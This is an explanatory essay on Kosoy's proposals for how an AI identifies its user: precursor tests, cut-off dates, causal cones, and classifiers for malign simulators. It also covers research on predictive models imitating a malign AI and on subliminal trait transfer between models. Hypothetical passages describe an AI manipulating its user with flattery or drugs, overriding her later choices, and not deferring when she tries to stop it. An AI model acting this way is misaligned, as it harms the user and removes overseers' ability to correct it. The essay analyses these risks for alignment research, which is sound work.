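The sub-agent fails partly because it could only switch the AI off after the AI has already run. Kosoy relies on a more basic reason, which is that the bridge transform works on a hypothesis that leaves open what the AI itself will do. The AI launches the sub-agent under some policies but not others, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that the sub-agent's program runs. The sub-agent therefore never gets onto the list of agents to test.

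That protection depends on leaving the AI's actions unspecified. Kosoy measures how closely two agents affect each other by supposing that one acts at random and working out how much the other would notice. Once the supposition includes the AI's actions, the agents those actions would create do run, so they become candidates again. This is presumably why she wanted the precursor test as well as the closeness standard.

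*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explicitly excludes descendants but doesn't restate the precursor test. Kosoy relies there on a loop of influence between Ana and the AI early in the AI's history, and an agent created much later would miss that period. But an AI could write and start a small program before Ana has read its first line of output, so "early" would have to mean very early. The designers could restore the precursor test with little new formalism, because the 2023 account of cause and effect already covers cases where the result of one computation controls whether another runs, and a precursor controls whether the AI runs.

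### When a hypothesis already settles what Ana does

Kosoy herself points out a gap in the definition. Suppose Θ is so detailed that it implies Ana starts the AI, perhaps because the laws of physics and the state of her brain on Sunday leave no other possibility. If the AI then alters Θ so that she leaves it off, she both starts the AI and doesn't. No possible world fits this contradiction, so the weight of the whole hypothesis goes to zero. Nothing sensible follows about whether the AI runs, so Ana doesn't count as a precursor even though she built the AI.

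Kosoy calls this kind of supposition a hard counterfactual. It makes sense only for matters that the hypothesis leaves open. An agent can safely treat its own future actions as open, but it can't assume that everyone else's are.

The gap is a problem because Ana is more likely to fail the test when a hypothesis implies more about her. If the designers added the test to the 2023 protocol as it stands, the AI would find no user under its most detailed hypotheses and would discard them.

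Kosoy suggests that the problem may be too small to matter, because a hypothesis that determines Ana's choice might take so many extra bits to describe that it gets almost no weight. That would be true if the hypothesis had to list her choices one by one. The argument seems less convincing if physics is deterministic, since a short set of laws and a simple starting state would then determine everyone's choices without extra bits.

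Leaving her choice open also causes a problem. Suppose Ana's life would be worth 4 to her without the AI and 10 with its help. An infra-Bayesian agent judges a policy by the worst case the hypothesis allows, and in the worst case here the AI never exists. No policy can guarantee more than 4, so under this hypothesis the AI has no reason to prefer helping Ana to doing nothing. Kosoy expects such a hypothesis to have about as much effect as one the evidence has refuted.

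Both problems disappear if Ana's decision depends on how the AI would behave. Kosoy compares this to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which someone fills a box according to a prediction of what the player will choose. If Ana will start the AI only if it will help her, the AI can secure the 10 by being helpful, and the hypothesis doesn't fix in advance what she does. Kosoy finds this plausible, and it is close to ordinary practice, since developers test a system and decide from its behaviour whether to release it. The actions of the dog and the mathematician didn't depend on how the AI would behave, but the AI can find Ana without recognising them as precursors.

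To handle the remaining cases, Kosoy also uses vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which she calls coarsenings. A coarsening allows everything the original allows, and more. The AI takes all the coarsenings of Θ in its prior, with their weights, and alters the whole collection so that Ana follows the other policy. It then scales up the remaining weight so that the total is 1 again. Kosoy calls the result a soft counterfactual.

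Suppose Θ implies that it rains on Monday and that Ana starts the AI. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that there are only three versions, with invented weights and ordinary probabilities:

- Θ itself has weight 0.5.
- A version that leaves the weather open, but in which Ana still starts the AI, has weight 0.4.
- A version that leaves Ana's choice open, and in which the AI runs only if she starts it, has weight 0.1.

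Suppose Ana leaves the AI off. Θ and the version with open weather become contradictory and lose all their weight. The version that left her choice open keeps its weight of 0.1, which scales up to 1. In that version the AI never runs, so Ana is correctly identified as a precursor.

The scaling could also let in people who have nothing to do with the AI. Suppose Θ implies that Zoe, a stranger in another town, eats toast on Monday. If the AI supposes that she eats porridge, Θ drops out as before. Some of the surviving versions leave only Zoe's breakfast open, so the AI still runs in them. If these have most of the weight, Zoe correctly fails the test. But "anything may happen" is a coarsening of every hypothesis, and it takes almost no bits to describe. If versions like that have most of the surviving weight, it no longer follows that the AI runs, and Zoe might pass. A finished definition would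 need a way to discount versions so vague that they imply nothing about the AI.

Kosoy has partly formalised the repair. Each step corresponds to an operation in her mathematics, but she gives no proof that together they pick out the right agents. She lists possible holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns about the proposal, and says that becoming confident in it will require mathematical research on how agents interact in her framework. She has also sketched another definition of cause, which applies the bridge transform twice to find the programs that affect whether the AI's program runs, but she wasn't entirely sure how one of its steps should go.

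### The cut in the user's own life

Even if the AI can't create a new user, it might change the one it has. Suppose that helping Ana with the novel would satisfy her wants to a level of 6 out of 10. With a few weeks of flattery and perhaps a drug, the AI could instead make her want only to look at a blank wall, then provide the wall and reach 10. An AI that pursues whatever Ana wants at the time would choose to change her in this way.

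COSI is supposed to prevent this with a cut-off date. The AI uses cause and effect to locate the point in Ana's life when it begins to influence her, and superimitates only Ana as she was before then. By the earlier Ana's standards, an afternoon in front of a wall is worth perhaps 1 and the novel is still worth 6, so the AI helps with the novel. Changing Ana does not change the standard by which the AI measures the outcome.

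In 2022 Kosoy expected the precursor test to rule out altered users by itself. If the AI modified people, she argued, only the unmodified people would count as precursors. An Ana who exists only because of what the AI did to her is then, in effect, one of its descendants. The argument works well for brain surgery, which replaces Ana's program with a different one. It works less well for flattery, which gives the same program new inputs, and that program could have kept the AI from existing. A cut-off date covers both cases. With one, designers also don't have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, because neither affects the standard.

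The AI uses Ana's past only to identify her program, so the cut-off doesn't restrict the AI to what she did. Even if nobody ever asked her whether she would like to live to 300, the AI can consider how her program would answer, and how it would respond to a year of conversations about the question.

More than one program fits Ana's past perfectly, though. One is Ana as she is. Another matches her until the AI starts at nine o'clock on Monday, and from then on its only goal is to get whatever is easiest for the AI to provide. If the AI breaks the tie by choosing the program with the shorter description, it chooses the first, because the second's description must also include a date and a new goal.

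The same rule could remove a real trait of Ana's. If she has never lost anyone close to her, a program without her particular way of grieving would be shorter and fit her past just as well. Her later behaviour might reveal the difference, but by then the AI has begun to influence her. Kosoy doesn't specify whether the AI may use what Ana does after the cut-off as evidence of what her program was like before it.

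The AI also has to reconstruct Ana's past from photographs, purchases, other people's memories and whatever else is left. It would gain nothing by forging her diary, since it would know the diary was forged and the forgery wouldn't change what she really wanted. However, Ben could forge the diary, or a fire could destroy it. A very capable AI would probably detect most forgeries, because the physical world is so interconnected that tampering leaves traces. But nobody has worked out how much of a person's past can be recovered in principle, or how much of it the AI needs.

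It is also unclear when influence begins. It may have begun before Monday at nine, since Ana probably ran the finished code in tests earlier and read the results. She may also have spent months thinking about how it would behave. Kosoy's notion of cause concerns computations, so a good enough prediction of the AI's output might count as influence by the AI, even before anyone has switched it on. Her Newcomb-style argument depends on predictions of this kind. An earlier cut-off probably does little harm if the AI loses a few months of evidence out of forty years, but it would do more harm if the user had spent most of her adult life designing the AI.

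Kosoy writes that with the cut-off there is "no perverse incentive to modify the user". The cut-off does remove the incentive to make the user easier to please, but the AI could have other reasons to change her. Suppose Ana decides, a year after the cut-off, that her novel is worthless and tries to delete it. The AI is working for the earlier Ana, who wanted the novel finished. It might hide the file or persuade her to keep it, unless the earlier Ana also cared about being left to make such decisions for herself. Most people do care about that, and an accurate inference of their values would include it. The cut-off can't guarantee this protection, which depends on how well the AI infers that part of her values.

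### Babies, copies and second thoughts

People born after the AI starts are the easiest to rule out. Many of them will exist only because of what the AI does, since even a small disturbance affects who meets whom and which child they conceive. These people are descendants in the relevant sense, even though the AI never meant to create them. Others would have been born whatever the AI did, but are born too late to prevent it from running. None of them can be the user, and their interests count only as far as Ana cares about them.

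An uploaded copy of Ana, meaning a computer program that reproduces the workings of her brain, is a harder case. Suppose the AI makes an exact copy. The copy runs the same program as Ana, and on the view that *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes, it doesn't matter that it runs on silicon. That program was already on the list because Ana runs it, so the copy adds no new goals. The AI can't raise its score by running a million copies unless Ana, before the cut-off, would have wanted them. If the AI edits the copy to make it more contented, the edited version is a different program whose existence depends on the AI, so it is ruled out as a descendant.

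If Ana uploaded herself years before the AI started, the upload passes the precursor test. By the time the AI starts, she and the upload have had different experiences. If both are in the room, the AI could count them as two users or as one program with two histories. If it counts two users, the 2023 protocol requires it to discard the hypothesis. That seems wasteful, because their shared program gives the same goals either way. Kosoy hasn't said how the AI should count them.

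The cut-off does not protect against earlier AIs. It removes only one program's influence, and whatever other systems did to Ana beforehand is part of her past. If a companion app spent five years teaching her to crave its approval, COSI would treat the craving as evidence of what she wants. An accurate inference might discount the craving if she would give it up on learning how she acquired it, but that depends on the formula for inferring goals, not the cut-off.

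New versions of the AI raise the same problem again. Suppose the developers replace it after a year with a new version, which is a different program that Ana could have kept from running. She then counts as the new version's precursor in her current state, including whatever the old version did to her, so the cut-off falls a year later. With annual releases, it moves forward every year. An old version that worked properly would have no reason to exploit this, because it serves Ana as she was before it started and would aim for its successor to serve that same Ana. A faulty version, or a predecessor built on other principles, might well change Ana to make her easy for its successor to please.

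The hardest case is a user who changes her mind for good reasons, though it is less difficult than it looks. If Ana stops eating fish because she learns that fish feel pain, her goals may be the same as before, and an AI that already knew this fact would have acted on those goals sooner than she did. Her policy before the cut-off also includes how she would respond to arguments she hadn't yet heard, so the goals inferred from it may already reflect some of her later conclusions. If she wanted room to reconsider, the AI has a reason to give it to her.

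But people's goals sometimes change for reasons other than learning new facts. In the 2023 text, Kosoy says the framework may need an extension for preferences that vary over time, though she doesn't connect them to the cut-off. She also suggests that the successive stages of a person may behave like a single agent through superrationality, which is cooperation between agents who each expect the others to reason as they do. Ana at forty would then give some weight to what Ana at sixty will want, because she would like Ana at twenty to have done the same for her. Kosoy starts with the simplest model, a person with one set of goals, and would extend it only when she understands it well and it clearly falls short. Even if superrationality works as she hopes, Ana at sixty gets only as much consideration as Ana at forty would have given her.

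*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), a paper in moral philosophy, takes nearly the opposite approach to AI advisors tailored to one person. It recommends that the advisor deliberate and decide together with the user, and confront her with discrepancies between the values she states, the values she aspires to, and her present or past actions. The paper argues that this should protect her values from being hijacked. Such an advisor can keep up with a change of mind, but it also influences the person whose values it follows, and COSI's cut-off is meant to make that influence harmless. If the advisor is much cleverer than the user, it's hard to see how her participation alone would keep her safe. COSI makes her safer from that kind of steering, but it also prevents her later growth from updating the AI's goals.

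Ana may also be unable to stop the AI. Kosoy lists this as a weakness of the 2022 version: once the AI is confident that it has found the right people, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Kosoy thinks good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. The cut-off makes the problem worse, because the Ana who asks the AI to stop is always older than the Ana it serves. If the AI has misjudged how much the earlier Ana valued being able to stop it, the later Ana has no authority to correct it.

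## Ruling out other AIs, aliens and animals

The precursor test rules out the AI's descendants, but the dog and the earlier AI can pass it, as Ana does. Even an alien civilisation might pass. If one living a thousand light years away could have sent something ten thousand years ago to destroy the Earth, then one of its possible policies leads to a universe in which the AI never runs.

In PreDCA, the AI was to serve all the human precursors together, so it needed a way to tell which precursors were human. Kosoy proposed a rough classifier with three classes:

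| Class | Who belongs in it | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Humans | Follows an aggregate of their utility functions |
| Irrelevant | Animals and earlier AIs | Ignores their goals but keeps the hypothesis |
| Malign | Agents that are definitely not humans, animals or earlier AIs | Discards the whole hypothesis |

The malign class is meant to catch simulators. Kosoy requires only that most malign simulation hypotheses, weighted by probability, contain at least one precursor that the classifier labels malign.

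Some mistakes would do much more harm than others. If the classifier labels the dog benign, the AI adds the dog's wishes to Ana's and Ben's, which probably makes little difference. The same mistake about animals in general would be worse, because precursors include every bear that could have eaten one of Ana's ancestors. If the classifier labels Ben irrelevant, he loses his say, but if it labels him malign, the AI discards every hypothesis in which he could have stopped the project, including the true one, and acts on the false ones that remain.

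That last mistake is hard to avoid when there are many precursors. Suppose a billion humans count as precursors and the classifier wrongly labels one in a million of them malign. It makes a thousand mistakes, and any one of them is enough to discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy's word "definitely" helps somewhat, because the AI keeps a hypothesis when it is unsure. But tolerating more doubt also lets more simulators through.

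Kosoy's notes are inconsistent about aliens. In her outline of the protocol, the malign class would include real aliens, so the AI would reject the true hypothesis merely because the universe contained somebody else who could have interfered. But in her description of the classifier, every nonhuman agent in the AI's past is irrelevant as long as the hypothesis is not a simulation. This second rule seems more sensible, but it requires the AI to tell aliens that left the Earth alone from simulators that are running it. Since the simulators may also be aliens, a classifier that examines only what an agent is like can't make that distinction.

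### What the classifier could use

Kosoy suggested four inputs: the agency score, an agent's computing resources, a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs.

The agency score might distinguish Ana from a dog, which presumably scores lower, and from a being that can simulate the Earth, which presumably scores far higher. Computing resources also distinguish her from such a being, because nobody on Earth has a computer that could run a world with people in it. But the simulator could be a creature of ordinary ability with an enormous computer. Whether the computer counts as part of the simulator depends on where the designers draw the boundary, which is already a problem in Ana's case.

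The neuroscientific model has to describe how a human brain computes, because agents in this framework are programs. Requiring humans to be made of living cells would exclude an uploaded copy of Ana. The AI would also have to recognise cells in its own model of the universe, and nobody knows how to specify that. A rough description may be enough to tell Ana from a dog, but it seems much less likely to exclude simulators, because the AI considers a vast number of hypotheses, and in some of them the simulator will resemble a human in every respect the model covers. A more detailed model would exclude more simulators, but also more real people with unusual brains.

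Kosoy listed the classifier among her main concerns about PreDCA. She wrote that she had no concrete plan for building one that was good enough, because it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

Kosoy wrote that her later idea of picking out one nearby user would make classification somewhat easier. The AI would no longer have to decide whether the mathematician, the bear or the alien is human, because none of them is near it. But she didn't expect this to remove the need to detect malign agents, since a simulation hypothesis might be arranged so that the AI identified the simulator as the user.

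The 2023 protocol has no classifier, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* relies on the tight loop of influence between the AI and the user to exclude other AIs, aliens and animals. This probably works for aliens, and it may work for animals such as dogs, which can't read the screen. Whether it is fair to leave out animals' interests is a separate question. The loop is least effective at excluding another AI, which can read the screen better than the user can.

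### Earlier AIs as precursors

Kosoy put earlier AIs in the same class as animals, as things in the background of the AI's creation, but earlier AIs now do much of the work of creating new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own figure and covers all its merged code, so it doesn't show how much of any particular new model Claude wrote. But an earlier AI is a precursor if it could have changed even a single line of the new model's code.

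AIs also shape their successors in ways other than writing code. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models write training data for other models, filter the text those models learn from, label which answers are better and judge the results. A trained neural network's program includes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A different training document would have produced slightly different weights, so every AI or person who wrote one of those documents is a precursor.

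An earlier AI can also be closer to the new one than Ana is. Suppose the new AI spends its first week in trials run by an earlier model, which sets each task, reads every word of the answer and sends back a mark. Ana looks in twice a day and reads a summary. The earlier model receives far more of the new AI's output than she does. The new AI also receives the earlier model's complete messages, but only a few typed lines and a camera image from Ana. By both standards, the earlier model makes a better user than Ana, and the precursor test doesn't rule it out, because the earlier model existed before the new AI.

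The new AI would superimitate the earlier model. If the earlier model's goals were close to Ana's, this might do little harm at first. But any errors in them would become part of the new AI's goal, and a later AI might make the same mistake about its own predecessor.

The designers could prevent this by keeping other AIs out of the room at the start. They would then have to give up AI-run trials during that period, which may put them at a serious disadvantage if competitors use such trials.

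They could also give the new AI a list of programs to ignore. Knowledge of other AIs would help most here, because a developer has the complete code and weights of its own earlier models. But a list of exact programs would miss a model that somebody had since retrained, and other companies keep their weights secret. Recognising AIs in general is harder. The agency score may not separate a capable AI from a person, and an AI that learned from human writing may share some of the traits that a rough model of human thought would include.

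### Language models that predict an AI

A less formal version of this problem already arises with language models, which first learn to predict mostly human-written text. If a user wants an answer like one a careful human expert would write, the model has to predict that expert's text and not an AI's. Unlike COSI, the model only continues the text as the predicted author would, but it can still predict the wrong author.

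Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat an advanced language model as a predictor that observes the world through a "camera", meaning the whole process by which events become training text. The model treats a prompt as what the camera has already recorded, infers what sort of world would produce that record, and predicts the next part. They propose prompts that lead the model to predict useful human work, such as AI safety research, and they consider it highly unsafe to have the model predict other AIs.

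They illustrate the danger with an article generated by a version of GPT-3.5. They gave the model the heading "The future of AI" and set it to choose the most likely continuation at each step, which produced a bland article about jobs and misuse. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the heading instead, it continued with the name Sophia. The text of the article may have changed the model's prediction of who wrote it. They caution that later training might have inclined this model to describe itself as an AI, and they got different text when they repeated the test later. A single sample is weak evidence, but their main argument doesn't depend on it.

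In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from two exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. As AIs improve, the same becomes true of essays, proofs and research papers, so the better the work a user asks for, the more likely the model is to predict an AI's work. AI-written text is also becoming more common in general.

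The worst case is a prediction of a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that wants to manipulate them. Let q be the probability the model gives to such an AI already existing, and p the probability that the requested text would appear if it didn't. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could produce any text it expected people to ask for. If it would certainly do so, then by Bayes' rule:

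Pr(malign AI | text) = q / [q + (1 − q)p]

Suppose q, the probability that a malign superintelligence exists, is one in a thousand. If a text would appear half the time anyway, the probability that the superintelligence wrote it is about 0.2 percent. For a breakthrough, that probability is about 9 percent if the breakthrough had a one in a hundred chance of appearing anyway, 50 percent if it had a one in a thousand chance, and 99 percent if it had a one in a hundred thousand chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why q limits how unlikely a text we can request. Once the requested text is less likely than the existence of a malign superintelligence, the model should attribute it to the superintelligence.

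This can happen as long as the predictor treats such an AI as possible, even if none exists and the training text contains no examples of one. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was trying to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write.

One of several ways to keep the model predicting humans is to describe a world in which AI is less likely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This reduces the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence later, but it doesn't reduce the chance that one already exists and has faked the evidence. The disaster is also unlikely, which brings the request closer to the limit.

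Designers could also train only on old text, so that the relevant q is what a model would have believed at that time, but they would lose everything people have written since. Or they could divide a large task into small requests that a human could plausibly fulfil. They can't feed one answer into the next request, though, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely than one that takes a year. If each request separately has a one in a thousand chance of producing a malign prediction, they should expect about one malign prediction in every thousand requests.

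Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can safely produce work at or slightly above the human level, but not work beyond anything a human society could conceivably do. They also acknowledge that the method alone may not make the world safer. Predicting the future is fairly safe when malign AIs are unlikely but dangerous when they are likely, which is when people need help.

The argument applies only to models that are predictors. Hubinger and colleagues think this is plausible for language models in their original form, but they are less sure about models further trained with human feedback. Developers usually train chatbots to answer as an AI assistant. If such a chatbot is still a predictor, it is predicting an AI by design, and its safety depends on which AI it has in effect learned to predict.

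Hubinger and colleagues also suggest removing all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns that its camera never records the output of an AI. The model would know that AIs exist but would never predict one as the author, which resembles PreDCA's irrelevant class. They see three weaknesses in this. First, if any AI text gets through, the rule that the camera never records AI output no longer fits the data. Second, nobody knows how to control which rule a model learns. Third, an AI could persuade a person to write what it wants, so that the text has a human author. The first weakness has become more serious as developers have begun to use AI-written training data deliberately. They can still remove unwanted content from this data, but later experiments show that a model can pick up traits from it that no reader would notice.

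### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). A "student" model acquires a preference from a "teacher" model by training on lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
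3. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. They train the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights, the effect appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

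Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a training method that needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. With Qwen, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. Conversations with a Qwen model normally start with a standard instruction that gives the model's name. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, one version mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with that instruction but only 12.9 percent without it. A model without this training mentioned them in 8.9 percent.

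Feng and colleagues dispute the part about rank. They adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for each rank, and found that the effect simply weakened as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest addition named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights can also pass on the preference, but it needs vastly more data. Larger datasets strengthened the effect. So did penalties that keep a student close to its original weights, though developers might have expected these to protect it. The effect therefore doesn't seem unique to LoRA, but this dispute doesn't settle how often it occurs in ordinary training.

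Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model, the starting point for training more specialised versions. In theory, when two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output moves it in roughly the other's direction, even if the output has nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in number experiments between Qwen and OLMo, another public model, in either direction, for cats, dogs or tigers. Qwen students of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named the cat 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training.

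Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the limit isn't absolute. They worked with small models that had learned only to predict text, and varied what teacher and student had in common. For each combination, they counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a comparison group that had trained on neutral numbers. The last column shows how much the preference typically rose among those students:

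| What teacher and student shared | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Some preference passes even between models with different designs, but very little. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

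To find what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained, but in OLMo only 5 to 36 percent did. At least in some models, then, the signal is largely a slight excess of certain numbers, which a person reading the lists would not recognise as a preference for bears.

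The effect also occurs with ordinary prose and with skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters in words and then answered ordinary questions. A student from the same base model became better at counting letters by training on those answers. A student from another model family, Nemotron, did not improve, scoring 9.5 percent against 9.3 percent for a comparison student and 9.8 percent with no training.

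These results don't yet show that a student adopts its teacher's goals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most studies use teachers that favour the animal being tested, so the results can't distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that has only become more likely to mention the animal. Naming a cat in answer to a question is also very different from pursuing an aim over months.

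The results weaken the case for relying on cleaned data. A developer can delete every sentence that reveals a teacher model's leanings, and the student model can still pick up some of those leanings. The risk is greatest when the two share a base model, as they do when a company trains several versions from one base and uses one version's answers to train the next. COSI wouldn't learn who its user is from examples, because the designers would define the user mathematically. But if they approximated that definition with a trained network, and an earlier AI supplied some of the training data, they would have to check for influences that aren't visible in the data.

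## Ruling out past humans by picking the person closest to the AI

The mathematician who died in 1852 passes every test so far, as an agent and a human being who could probably have prevented the AI from existing by burning a few notebooks. Many other dead people also pass, and so does Ben. To single out Ana, Kosoy proposes measuring how quickly and how fully each agent and the AI affect each other, then picking the agent that is closest to the AI by this measure.

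The measure excludes the mathematician without any rule about dates or deaths, because nothing the AI does can affect someone who died in 1852. It excludes Ben because the AI's actions affect him less than they affect Ana.

### Measuring influence in bits

For any two agents, G and H, the AI supposes that G acts at random at some point or over some stretch of its life, and works out how much H's later observations would reveal about what G did. The AI does this inside its model of the world, so nobody actually has to act at random.

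If we suppose that the AI acts at random, we can distinguish influence from coincidence. For example, if the AI prints a greeting at nine every morning, and Zoe hears church bells in another town at the same time, then what she hears is correlated with what the AI prints, though neither affects the other. If the AI prints random symbols instead, the correlation disappears. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason.

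The amount that H's observations reveal is their mutual information with G's actions. For an action X and an observation Y, it is:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

The sum runs over every possible pair of an action x and an observation y. p(x, y) is the probability that the two occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. If the action and the observation are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. The sum also equals the uncertainty about the action before the observation minus the average uncertainty after it.

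In an invented example, the AI prints one of 16 equally likely symbols. It takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits to say which one.

- Ana reads every symbol, so no uncertainty remains. She scores 4 bits.
- Ben, who keeps walking past the open door, sees a random quarter of the symbols. Three times out of four he is left with all 4 bits of uncertainty, which makes an average of 3. He scores 4 − 3 = 1 bit.
- The mathematician sees none of them and scores 0 bits.

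The measure counts the information that reaches an agent, whether or not the agent understands it. A dog facing the screen receives much the same pattern of light as Ana. If the designers draw the dog's boundary at its eyes, the dog may score close to 4 bits even though it can't read. Keeping the dog out of the room would be better than assuming it will score low because it can't read.

Kosoy's sketch leaves some of the definition open, because mutual information requires a probability for every outcome and hypotheses in her framework don't always assign one. If a hypothesis gives no probability for whether the door to the hall is shut, Ben's score could be 0 bits or 1 bit, and the designers would need a rule for choosing between them.

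Supposing that Ana acts at random has the same problem as the precursor test when a hypothesis already determines what she does, so the AI would presumably need Kosoy's soft counterfactuals here too.

### Causal cones

In physics, an event's future light cone is everything that a signal from the event could reach, and its past light cone is everything that could have sent a signal to it. Kosoy defines similar cones using mutual information. The future cone starts from the AI's origin and contains every point in an agent's life at which the AI's actions can affect what the agent observes. The past cone starts from some later time t in the AI's life and contains every point at which an agent's actions can affect what the AI has observed by then.

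An agent with a point in both cones is in a loop with the AI, because the AI affects the agent and the agent affects the AI in return before time t. As t increases, the past cone includes more of the world, so more agents have time to complete a loop.

Suppose the AI starts at nine on Monday and prints a line of text. The times are again invented:

- Ana reads the line after 5 seconds and types a reply, which arrives after 20 seconds. She is in both cones once t reaches 20 seconds.
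- Ben hears over lunch that the AI is working and comes by to ask it a question. He is in both cones once t reaches about four hours.
- A civilisation a thousand light years away can't complete a loop in less than two thousand years.
- The mathematician is in the past cone whatever t is, because those old ideas shaped what the AI observes. But no value of t puts the mathematician in the future cone.

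Kosoy wrote that, to a first approximation, the user is the precursor that meets both cones at the smallest t. In this list, the user is Ana. The rule also excludes everyone who died before the AI could affect anything, which is nearly everyone who has ever lived.

It can still pick someone who has died, though. Suppose an engineer, Carla, tested the finished program in March, typing questions and reading the answers, and died in June. If the AI's life begins when its program first runs anywhere, Carla completed a loop with it months before Ana sat down at the terminal, so the smallest t is Carla's. The designers could have Ana run the tests herself, or change the code after testing so that a different program starts on Monday. But in this framework, a person who has seen what one program does may know a lot about what a nearly identical program will do, so a small change might not be enough.

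### From the fastest loop to the fullest one

A rule that picks the smallest t favours whatever responds fastest, and people respond slowly. The dog may bark at the AI's first beep, and the microphone will pick up the bark before Ana has finished reading a word. If the earlier AI is on the same network, it can reply in milliseconds.

The cones also need a threshold for how much information counts, because almost everything in a building affects everything else a little. For example, the hum of the AI's computer fan carries through the wall to Ben's office. If any trace of information were enough, Ben would be in the future cone within seconds of the start.

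Ana could pass a very high threshold in one direction, because she sees every symbol the AI prints and her observations therefore carry nearly as much information about its actions as anything could. But the AI observes Ana much less well. Kosoy doubts that its sensors could measure every nerve signal leaving the user's brain. A camera records Ana's face and hands but not the tension in her back or the word she almost said. A threshold close to the maximum in both directions would therefore exclude Ana along with everybody else, while one low enough to admit her might also admit Ben and the dog.

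So Kosoy refined the rule. The designers fix t at a value by which they expect only the user to have completed a loop. The AI then selects the agent that stays in both cones at the highest threshold of mutual information. Kosoy states this in words, but it seems to amount to the following, where s is a moment in agent H's life:

closeness(H) = the maximum over s of min[I(AI's actions; H's observations at s), I(H's actions at s; AI's observations by t)]

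The formula takes the smaller of the two quantities because an agent has to be in both cones and is excluded once it falls outside either one. The table below applies the formula to the first ten minutes, in which the AI prints ten of the 16 symbols, or 40 bits. Every figure is invented.

| Agent | AI's output that reaches it | Its own actions that reach the AI | Weaker direction, in bits | Weaker direction, as a share |
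|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 of 40 bits | 50 of 1,000 bits | 40 | 5% |
| Ben | 10 of 40 bits | 5 of 1,000 bits | 5 | 0.5% |
| The dog | 8 of 40 bits | 30 of 500 bits | 8 | 6% |
| The mathematician | 0 of 40 bits | 3 of 1,000 bits | 0 | 0% |
| The earlier AI, over a network | 40 of 40 bits | 60 of 60 bits | 40 | 100% |

Ana scores far higher than Ben and the dog in bits, but the dog narrowly beats her when the score is a fraction of the possible total. This is because the dog can do fewer things than she can, and the camera catches more of its range. It is unclear from Kosoy's wording which measure she intends. Bits seem like the better choice, at least for ruling out dogs.

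Neither unit rules out the earlier AI. It ties with Ana in bits, because no agent can receive more than the 40 bits that the AI outputs. Its share is much higher than Ana's, because a machine that communicates only through a cable has no inner life that a camera would fail to record.

The designers have to choose t from what they know about the room, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. If t is ten seconds, Ana hasn't typed anything yet, so nobody qualifies. If t is a day, Ben may have read the whole transcript and sent a long reply. He would then have received all 40 bits, and he would tie with Ana if his reply contained at least as many. Setting t somewhat too long does less harm under the refined rule than under the original one, because a latecomer has to match Ana's loop, not just complete one, but the designers still have to be right about who could do that.

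### The room

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* relies more on the physical setup than on a formula. The user can read everything the AI prints on a terminal, and a camera shows the AI many, but not all, of the user's outputs. The two reply to each other quickly, and their replies contain a lot of information.

The text doesn't repeat the 2022 definitions of t or of mutual information, and it gives no figure for how tight the loop has to be. It does imply a different kind of rule from Kosoy's 2022 one, in which the AI selected whichever agent was closest. She later explained that any agent within a certain threshold of closeness would count as a user, and that the AI would discard hypotheses with several users or none. The 2023 protocol also discards such hypotheses.

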